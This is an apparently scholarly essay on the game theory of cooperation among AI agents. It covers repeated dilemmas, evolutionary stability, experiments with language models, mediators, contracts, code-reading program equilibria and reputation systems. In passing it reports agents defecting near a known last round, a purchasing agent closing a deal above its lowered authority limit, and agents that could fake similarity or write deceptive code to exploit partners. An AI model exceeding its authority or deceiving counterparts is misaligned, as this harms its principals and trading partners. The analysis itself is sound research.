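In the calculation of market selection, agents met strangers and never saw them again, so a defector kept everything it took. But if two purchasing agents trade every week, one that defects this week can lose its partner's cooperation the next. We can use game theory to work out when that threat is strong enough to deter defection. "Stable" can mean at least five things, and a strategy can be stable in one sense but not in another, so the common summary that repetition makes cooperation stable is ambiguous.

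### How repetition changes the dilemma

Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round the match continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Both agents play Grim, a strategy of cooperating until the other agent defects and then defecting for the rest of the match.

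An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects in the first round gets 3. After that, the best it can do against permanent retaliation is to defect as well, for 1 point a round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2, which means the match must last at least two rounds on average. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P are again the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

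This makes cooperation an equilibrium, but there are many others. If δ is high enough, every pair of achievable average payoffs that gives both players at least the mutual defection payoff can arise in equilibrium. This is the folk theorem, as stated for this game in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018). Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any δ, because an agent whose partner always defects only loses by cooperating.

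Very unequal deals can also be equilibria. Suppose A and B both cooperate for two rounds, then A defects while B cooperates, and they repeat this cycle. If either breaks the pattern, both defect from then on. A averages 2.33 points per round and B averages 1.33. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1, and the deal holds if δ is above about 0.83. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium two agents will reach, so an agent that reliably plays equilibrium strategies could exploit its partner, be exploited, or never cooperate.

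### Five meanings of "stable"

| Stable against | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's deviation | One agent changes its strategy while the others keep theirs | A purchasing agent stops honouring a deal |
| Mistakes | An agent defects by accident | A payment fails and looks like a broken promise |
| Rare new strategies | A few agents behave differently, and principals copy whatever scores well | A developer releases a more trusting model |
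| Changed payoffs | The agents stay the same but the stakes change | A shortage makes cheating more profitable |
| Changed partners | Agents move on before anybody can retaliate | An agent uses a new supplier every week |

The threshold of 1/2 covers only deviation by a single agent, which is what a Nash equilibrium tests. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, passes that test at the same threshold. It also won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised to find good strategies for the repeated game, but it does much worse on the other tests.

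### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, so B now defects alone. A then retaliates for that, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. The new mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation. Over a very long match, they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns. Their average is (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4, or 1.5 points, a result that Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) give in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*

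Making mistakes rarer delays the decline, sometimes by long enough to matter, but doesn't raise this average. If each agent errs in 1 per cent of its moves, a ten-round match has an 82 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. The problem is serious for agents that deal with each other thousands of times. Grim does even worse than tit-for-tat in long matches, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good and the average falls towards 1.

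Forgiveness repairs most of the damage from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with some probability q. If q is 1/3, a dispute lasts three rounds on average, including the round with the mistake. If 1 per cent of moves are errors, two such agents average about 1.97 points per round in the long run.

An agent that forgives too easily can be exploited. Defecting against generous tit-for-tat gains 1 point now but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1 − q, which reduces the defector's later payoff by 2δ(1 − q) on average. This deters defection only if the loss is at least 1, so q can be at most 1 − 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, an agent can forgive up to 44 per cent of defections, and at δ = 0.75 a third of them. At δ = 1/2, when the relationship is only just long enough to support cooperation, it can't forgive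 any, even mistaken ones.

Language models can retaliate and forgive, at least when prompted to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini repeatedly choose how much of a good to take, with the price rising as the total rose. Two agents gradually reduced their quantities from the equilibrium level of 5 to 3.75, which was best for both. The experimenters then made one of them take 5.625 for one round. The other retaliated by taking 5, but returned to 3.75 as soon as the first made amends by cutting its quantity to 2.5. The agents may not have thought of this policy themselves, since the paper's sample prompt for cooperative play tells an agent to match cooperation and punish exploitation.

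### How trusting agents let defectors in

The test against new strategies assumes, like the market calculation, that successful strategies spread by copying. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, every rare alternative does worse. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) argued that no strategy can meet this standard without randomising. This cast doubt on Axelrod's conclusion that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

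A population of tit-for-tat players can gradually lose its ability to retaliate. If nobody makes mistakes, agents that always cooperate behave exactly like the others and earn the same, so their share of the population can grow by chance, which biologists call drift. Nobody notices the loss because nobody has needed to retaliate.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally, while the rest play tit-for-tat. Both types average 2 points a round. A rare defector averages 1.2 points against tit-for-tat (3 in the first round and 1 afterwards) and 3 against an unconditional cooperator, so its overall average is 1.2 + 1.8y. It does better than both other types once y exceeds 4/9 (44 per cent). The same limit applies to forgiveness, because a defector earns as much from partners who each forgive 4/9 of its defections as from a population in which 4/9 never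 retaliate. Longer matches raise the limit, but never above half.

Defectors can lose a population they have taken over. Tit-for-tat agents earn so much from playing each other that, at δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once about 11 per cent of the population uses it. In a finite population, tit-for-tat can reach that share by chance, starting from a few agents.

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) analyses finite populations that can play constant defection, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, and finds that they cycle through the strategies in that order. The population can spend virtually all of its time at tit-for-tat. Under standard theory for infinitely large populations, we would expect constant defection instead, because it is the only one of the three that scores strictly higher against itself than the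 others score against it. A cooperative strategy can therefore predominate even if it is not evolutionarily stable.

But mistakes reverse this result. In their 2007 model, where matches are very long and agents sometimes err, a large population with the same three strategies spends nearly all its time at constant defection. Unconditional cooperators now have an advantage over tit-for-tat players, because they average almost 2 points against a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players average only 1.5 with each other. Tit-for-tat therefore declines quickly, even without drift.

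Forgiving strategies can help here too, if they don't forgive too much. Imhof and colleagues calculated how a population of 10,000 divides its time among strategies when it can also play win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. They then added versions of generous tit-for-tat. The figures below are for a dilemma in which cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, as it does here.

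| Generous strategy added | Time at constant defection | Time at the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – |
| Forgives 1 defection in 10 | 30% | 67% |
| Forgives 1 in 3 | 46% | 49% |
| Forgives 1 in 2 | 89% | 6% |

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that no strategy can escape the cycle when matches are long enough. For any equilibrium, a second strategy does equally well and can spread by chance, and its presence gives a third strategy an advantage. The proof covers repeated games in general where individual and collective interests conflict.

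Drift can also destabilise bad equilibria. A population of constant defectors can drift towards agents that defect in the first round and then copy their partner, since the two types behave identically while everybody defects. An agent that cooperates twice before it starts copying can then establish cooperation with these copiers and spread. García and van Veelen later ran simulations in which strategies were programs of unlimited length, and the populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. They argue that how sophisticated the strategies are may make little difference to these cycles, and that how new strategies arise matters more.

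The proof establishes that a way out of cooperation exists, but not how long a population will take to find it. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) uses a more lenient test, which a strategy passes if a single mutant's chance of taking over a population of N agents is at most 1/N. A mutant that does neither better nor worse than the rest has exactly that chance, so drift doesn't count as a failure. The paper finds generous strategies that pass this test against opponents with any length of memory. In a population of a thousand, each mutant would have at most a one in a thousand chance of replacing such a strategy, so cooperation could last a long time despite García and van Veelen's theorem.

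I doubt that AI agents would benefit fully from this delay. Drift is slow because individuals change one at a time, whereas a provider can change every agent running on its model with one update. If a single model runs half of the agents in a market and an update makes it more trusting, the share of unconditional cooperators could pass 44 per cent at once. The update might even look like an improvement in tests that include mistakes but no defectors.

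Mistakes also help cooperation in one way. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that Boyd and Lorberbaum's result no longer holds if there is always some chance of error. Errors eventually produce every possible situation, so a mutant strategy that differs anywhere from the common one will earn a different amount, even if the two usually behave alike. A strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Developers could similarly stage occasional defections to check that agents still respond to them.

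### New payoffs and new partners

Cooperation that survives all of this may still depend on the stakes. If a lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the threshold for δ under permanent retaliation rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The same two agents, each with a δ of 0.6, would have good reason to cooperate before the change and none afterwards.

Small changes in the gains from cooperation can also have large effects on populations. In the 2007 model without generous tit-for-tat, the population spends 92 per cent of its time at constant defection when cooperation gives the partner 2 points. When cooperation gives 2.5 points, that share falls to about 3 per cent, and the population spends nearly all the remaining time at win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a constant defector in every other round, so the defector earns an average of 2 points per round in our dilemma. Cooperators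 earn the same amount from each other, so win-stay, lose-shift barely deters defection until the gains from cooperation are larger.

Yao and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt change with language models. When one agent valued the good slightly more than the other agent did, the two kept to similar quantities. As the gap widened, the agents suddenly switched to pursuing their own best replies. If this is typical, a deployer who watches for a gradual decline in cooperation may get no warning.

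A change of partners weakens cooperation in a different way, because the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Other agents can still punish the defector if they can see its record. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) proves that simple records can support cooperation that withstands small groups of agents using other strategies, if agents stay in the population for a long time and errors are rare. Let g be what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator and l what it loses by cooperating with a defector, both measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. The result also requires g to be less than l/(1 + l). In our dilemma, g and l are both 1, so the condition fails (1 is more than 1/2). When the condition holds, strategies based on these records can keep at most l/(1 + l) of the population cooperating.

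Evidence on how language models react to new partners is mixed. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people played a dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Reshuffling the neighbours every round lowered people's cooperation from 37 to 29 per cent on a regular grid and from 41 to 32 per cent on an uneven network. With Llama 4 agents, cooperation fell from 29 to 24 per cent on the grid but rose from 31 to 36 per cent on the uneven network.

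### A known last round

Everything so far assumes that agents don't know when their match will end. Suppose they know it has exactly ten rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth round, so both agents defect in it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't earn cooperation in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so if both agents are rational and know that the other is, they never cooperate. A contract with a fixed end date creates a known last round, and the announced retirement of a model might too.

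Language models seem to follow only part of this argument. In a ten-round game, one of Yao and colleagues' agents began taking slightly more than its cooperative share in the ninth round, and in the tenth an agent played its exact best reply. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that Llama 4 Maverick often started defecting towards the end of 20-round games, and that Qwen3 took advantage of the last round. These agents cooperated for most of the game, which is more than the theory predicts. Cooperation may break down earlier if models learn to reason further back from the end.

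An agent gains by defecting early only if its partner keeps cooperating for longer. If A defects only in the tenth round and B always cooperates, A gets 21 points instead of the 20 it would get if both always cooperated. If B expects this, B does best to start defecting in the ninth round. But if both agents reason this way and defect in the last k rounds, each gets 20 − k points, and neither ever gets the 3 points for defecting while the other cooperates.

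Anthropic observed something like this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say whether the defections came near the end, so the last round is only one possible explanation. Anthropic also saw similar uniformity when 30 agents started on a shared game project simultaneously and 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name.

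Differences between people provide some protection against such a collapse, because some members of a group defect early while others hold out, which gives the group time to react. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found much less variation among their agents than among people. On the regular grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points for Llama 4 agents and 17 for people.

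### Should copies cooperate with each other?

Similarity could also be a reason to cooperate, even in a single round. If two exact copies receive the same prompt and will certainly make the same choice, either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each.

Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A gains a point by defecting whatever B does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its choice as evidence. A's cooperation is strong evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so A should compare the 2 points it gets if both cooperate with the 1 point it gets if both defect. The dispute matters more for AI agents than for people because AI agents can interact with exact copies of themselves.

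Similarity can support cooperation even if this dispute remains unsettled. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that receive a credible signal of how much their policies differ. Suppose each agent cooperates only if the signal shows a small difference. A developer who secretly changes one agent into a defector also makes it less similar to the other, which then defects too. Because the change causes the other agent to defect, even a causal decision theorist would advise against making it.

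*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium concept that covers partial similarity. Let b be the probability that, if one agent switches strategy, the other makes the same switch. When both cooperate, an agent that considers defecting expects a payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b. This is no better than the 2 it gets from cooperating if b is at least 1/2. When both defect, an agent that considers cooperating expects 2b, which is better than the 1 it gets from defecting if b is above 1/2. So in our dilemma, agents cooperate if they are similar enough and defect if they are not. The concept is the ordinary Nash equilibrium at b = 0 and describes exact copies at b = 1.

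Cooperation is harder to guarantee in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that n agents in such an equilibrium lose at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of their payoff range compared with the best outcome in which all act alike. With b = 0.95, that limit is 5 per cent for two agents and 37 per cent for ten. Exact copies are also rarer than they seem, because two agents need the same prompt and surrounding software as well as the same model. The three Claude agents that fought over a backend were copies of one model but had conflicting instructions.

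The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is playing against itself, as Long and Teplica did in a 20-round game. In each round, two models each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A model gets back only 0.8 for each point it contributes, but 1.6 if a copy always matches its contribution. A model that reasons from similarity should therefore give more when told it is playing itself, whatever its instructions. In half of the games, the experimenters told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent", and in the other half they falsely named the model itself as the opponent. GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

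| Change in points given per round when told it faces itself | Both told to prioritise the common good | Both told to prioritise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The selfish models gave more, as reasoning from similarity would suggest, but the cooperative models gave less. (One sentence in the paper says that the selfish models also gave less, but the paper's own figures contradict it.) The effect also depended heavily on how the game was presented. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without restating the rules each round or asking for reasoning. The changes for these two pairs of prompts shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some reversed direction. In the original version, Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repeated reminders that it was playing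 "Claude Sonnet 4", and in one game it interpreted them as emphasising competition. So the models may have been responding more to an odd prompt than to being told they were playing themselves.

Kundu and colleagues instead gave nine models, most of them newer, a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and asked them to play a one-shot dilemma. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, switching over completely somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended, in its reasoning, to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each figure rests on only ten answers, though the pattern across the six models is too regular to be chance.

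The models' written reasoning nearly always appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the common good, so they apparently cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models are more favourable to evidential decision theory. This kind of cooperation might therefore become more common as models improve, unlike cooperation that depends on models not noticing that they could gain by defecting.

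This cooperation is also easy to trigger without good reason. The task used to measure similarity hardly affected how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves, they consistently rated another model's reasoning as very similar to their own. A defector could exploit this by claiming a high score, then taking 3 points and leaving its partner with 0.

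## Which rules keep self-interested agents cooperating?

An agent may cooperate because it expects to meet its partner again or because its partner resembles it, but both reasons depend on how the agent reads the situation. Rules can give it a firmer reason. Tewolde and colleagues compare four kinds: repeating the game with the same partner, showing agents each other's records, letting a mediator act for them, and letting them sign contracts. All four leave an agent free to act as it would have in the original game, and none adds points from outside, as a subsidy would.

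### Four rules for one dilemma

Repeating the game is the simplest way to sustain cooperation. In the dilemma used so far (2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other agent), the threat of retaliation deters defection if the probability of another round, δ, is at least 1/2.

Reputation extends this threat to agents that change partners every round. Suppose each agent starts with a good reputation and permanently loses it if it defects against a partner that also has one. Every agent cooperates with partners that have good reputations and defects against the rest. A defector then gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, as it would against a single unforgiving partner, so cooperating is again at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ 1/2.

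Such a system needs detailed records. Suppose the record shows only whether an agent has ever defected, and everybody defects against those who have. When an agent with a clean record meets a defector, punishing it earns 1 point instead of 0 but spoils the punisher's own record, which lowers its later payoff from 2 points to 1 per round. Cooperating with the defector is therefore better whenever δ is above 1/2, so agents prefer not to punish in exactly the cases where the threat of punishment could deter defection. To tell a punisher from a cheat, agents have to know whom it defected against and what that partner had done before.

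A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everybody knows in advance. Here the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoffs.

| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
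| A defects itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating earns A at least as much as any other choice, and more if B also delegates. A mediator that only gives advice, like the one in GT-HarmBench, can't guarantee this, because an agent can still gain by ignoring the advice.

Contracts change the payoffs themselves. Suppose the agents agree that a lone defector will pay t points to the partner that cooperated.

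| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| A defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Suppose a lone defector must pay its victim t points. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if t is above 1. At t = 1.5, for example, a lone defector and its victim would each end up with 1.5 points. Neither agent would want to defect, so no payment would be made. If t is above 2, however, an agent earns more by cooperating while its partner defects than it does when both cooperate, so it gains by provoking a defection.

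Selfish agents have a reason to accept this contract because each gets 2 with it and 1 without it. It takes effect only if both accept. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that payments each player can promise without the other's agreement do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four rules. If every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the game, a mediator or a contract lets the players get that combination's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition or reputation does too, if δ is high enough. The resulting equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning each player would still want to follow its strategy after any sequence of moves, including one that obliges it to punish another player. For reputation, this requires the detailed records. With simple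 ones, the proof yields only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these rules, because an agent gains nothing by accepting a contract it expects the other to reject, or by delegating when the other won't. The theorem also doesn't rank the rules, since all of them can in principle support the same outcome, and it assumes that each rule works as announced.

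### How well language models use the rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counting it as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game described earlier, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to entrust money to another, which decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by undercutting the other slightly, which pushes both prices down to 2.

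The six models played in every possible combination three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the agents saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal, then the agents voted and played under the winning proposal.

The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. 0 per cent is the payoff when everybody defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The figures for single games are converted from the average payoffs in the paper.

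| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Reputation, simple records | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% | – |
| Reputation, detailed records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% | 100% |
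| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Without any added rule, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts beat mediators by about 11 points on average, almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two rules were within 5 points. Much of the mediators' shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

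The gains from contracts were not always evenly shared. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets when none contribute. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. In a separate stag hunt test, where the agents only had to coordinate on the better outcome, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still regularly missed it under contracts, but not under the other rules. GT-HarmBench similarly found that contracts made results worse in the game of Chicken, so a contract can do harm when the agents' problem isn't a temptation to defect.

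The models achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain when they played repeatedly with one partner. When partners varied and cooperation depended on reputation, they achieved only 32 per cent with simple records and 23 per cent with detailed ones. In theory, detailed records make punishment credible, but here they reduced cooperation. The models seem to have responded poorly to their partners' records. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had just defected. If they didn't distinguish agents that defected to punish from agents that defected to cheat, a few defectors could have set off retaliation that spread from partner to partner.

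Changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. All these values are above the threshold of 1/2, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. Under reputation, however, a lower δ went with more cooperation, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Selection under the rules

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of principals switching to more successful models. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and increased the shares of those that scored well over 1,000 steps. Without added rules, selection removed the little cooperation there was, as in the earlier calculation of market selection. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, because the models that used the rules well earned more and displaced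 those that didn't. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because partners change constantly and no pairing has a fixed payoff.

Selection acted on only six fixed models, so nobody could add one that exploited the survivors, or a more trusting one that let defectors back in. García and van Veelen proved that no strategy is permanently safe in long repeated games, which is a reason to doubt that the 99 per cent under repetition would last in an open market. Contracts are less vulnerable to new entrants, since a payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice against any opponent.

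These results are a reason to change the situation agents face rather than trust their dispositions. With the same weights and the same selfish goal, the newer models almost always defected without rules and cooperated most of the time under contracts. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract and every mediator's plan without fail, so CoopEval tested whether models can use enforceable rules, not whether anyone could enforce them between companies.

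### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might be able to cooperate without an enforcer by showing each other their code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Tennenholtz with first defining equilibria between such programs, in 2004.

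The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If A submits CliqueBot, B gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), programs can support the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem gives for repeated games. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every ordinary Nash equilibrium also survives if the players submit programs that ignore each other's code. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, a weakness that repeated games share.

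CliqueBot is also fragile, because two versions that differ in a single character defect against each other. FairBot avoids this problem. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof existed, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and both cooperate. The 2016 paper extends this reasoning to programs with limited time to search.

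Caspar Oesterheld and others have developed a method based on simulation instead of proof. Each program could simulate the other and copy its choice, but the simulated program would then simulate the first, and so on forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns a default action, such as defection, to a program that never stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that are designed to stop because they cooperate without simulating anything with a small probability ε. The chain of simulations therefore ends eventually, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.05, it gets 1.1 on average, and a chain runs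 for about 20 steps. With three players and the same ε, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so their number could grow without end.

This theory applies poorly to language models. A model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights, and nobody can currently prove from them what an agent will do in a negotiation. Two agents could check whether they are exact copies, but they would have to compare prompts as well as weights, and a company won't reveal a prompt containing the highest price it would pay. Simulating the other agent requires a working copy of it, which many developers keep secret. Each agent would also need evidence that the code it has read is the code the other agent will run.

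*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) tries a looser version, in which language models read an opponent's code and infer what it will do instead of proving it. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if the models make some errors. Suppose A correctly predicts whether B's program will cooperate with probability a, and cooperates when it predicts that B will. B gets 2a on average by cooperating and 3 − 2a by defecting, so B does better by cooperating if A is right more than three quarters of the time. That standard isn't hard to meet when B's code isn't written to mislead, but an agent that planned to defect would write its program to look cooperative.

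### Who enforces the contract?

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) survey systems outside agents that could shape how agents deal with each other. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. As ways to enforce agreements, they consider legal contracts, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically) and escrow, in which a third party holds money until the parties have done what they promised.

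In the dilemma, each agent could put 1.5 points into escrow before acting, and a lone defector would forfeit its deposit to the other. This removes the need to pursue a defector for payment, but someone still has to establish who defected. Chan and colleagues give the example of a smart contract about a building, which needs a reliable source of data on the building's condition. If the observer detects only half of all defections, the penalty t has to be above 2 to deter them. But larger penalties can't simply offset poor detection, because they also make false accusations more profitable. An agent that gets away with accusing a cooperative partner keeps its 2 points and collects t as well.

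A commitment built into an agent may not hold either, because its owner can shut the agent down. A commitment that binds the principal's money is safer for the other side, but then an agent's mistake can bind the principal too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for Australia's industry department, gives the example of a purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. Its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

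Reid and colleagues suggest human approval for large commitments and a cooling-off period before transactions become final. Both protect principals, but they also weaken the contract. If a defector can cancel during the cooling-off period and keep what it gained, it no longer faces the threat of payment. To prevent this, cancellation would have to undo the whole exchange, but reversing a transaction can't take back a secret or repair physical damage.

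### Who controls the mediator?

Agents in CoopEval could inspect a mediator's whole plan and vote on it, but in a marketplace, the company that runs the platform would probably choose the plan. That company may also sell its own goods there.

Suppose both agents delegate to the mediator, but in a fraction z of rounds it secretly favours A by defecting for A and cooperating for B. B then averages 2(1 − z) points. If B withdraws and defects, the mediator defects for A and B gets 1 point, so B is better off staying as long as z is below 1/2. At z = 1/3, for example, A averages 2.33 points and B averages 1.33. B's continued use of the mediator is therefore no evidence that the mediator treats it fairly.

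Competition could put pressure on a dishonest mediator, but agents need to use the same mediator as their partners. Chan and colleagues expect such network effects to help large companies win even when smaller competitors offer better features. A dominant company could also refuse to recognise identities or reputations from other systems. A flawed system is also hard to replace once everybody depends on it. Their example is the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that allows these claims to be verified.

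### What happens when an agent changes its name?

Reputation works only if agents keep their identities, as Reid and colleagues note. If agents can change names freely and strangers start with a good record, an agent can defect in every round, return under another name and average 3 points instead of 2. Suppose each new name comes with a deduction of c points. A defector gains 1 point now but, if the game continues (with probability δ), loses c points to restore its reputation, so defection is unprofitable once c is above 1/δ, or 1.25 points at δ = 0.8. An honest newcomer loses those points once, then expects 10 points over an average of five rounds, compared with 5 among defectors, so the deduction would not keep honest agents away.

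However, the fee has to match the most an agent could gain by defecting. A fee of 1.25 would not stop an agent from building up a good record in small deals and then defecting in one where it gains 100 points. A single operator could also give several of its agents good records by having them trade with each other. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that such operators are hard to find because one agent can run many apparently independent accounts, and people harmed by an agent see the interaction but have no direct way to connect it to whoever is responsible.

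Chan and colleagues therefore propose linking agents to legal identities, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only if something goes wrong. Records would then attach to a company or person, who can't start over as easily as a program can. This seems better than attaching them to the model, because one version's record is weak evidence of how the next will behave. But the intermediary would hold sensitive data, and less anonymity can endanger whistleblowers.

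Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Confirming that an agent is trustworthy is harder. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

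### What if some agents stay outside?

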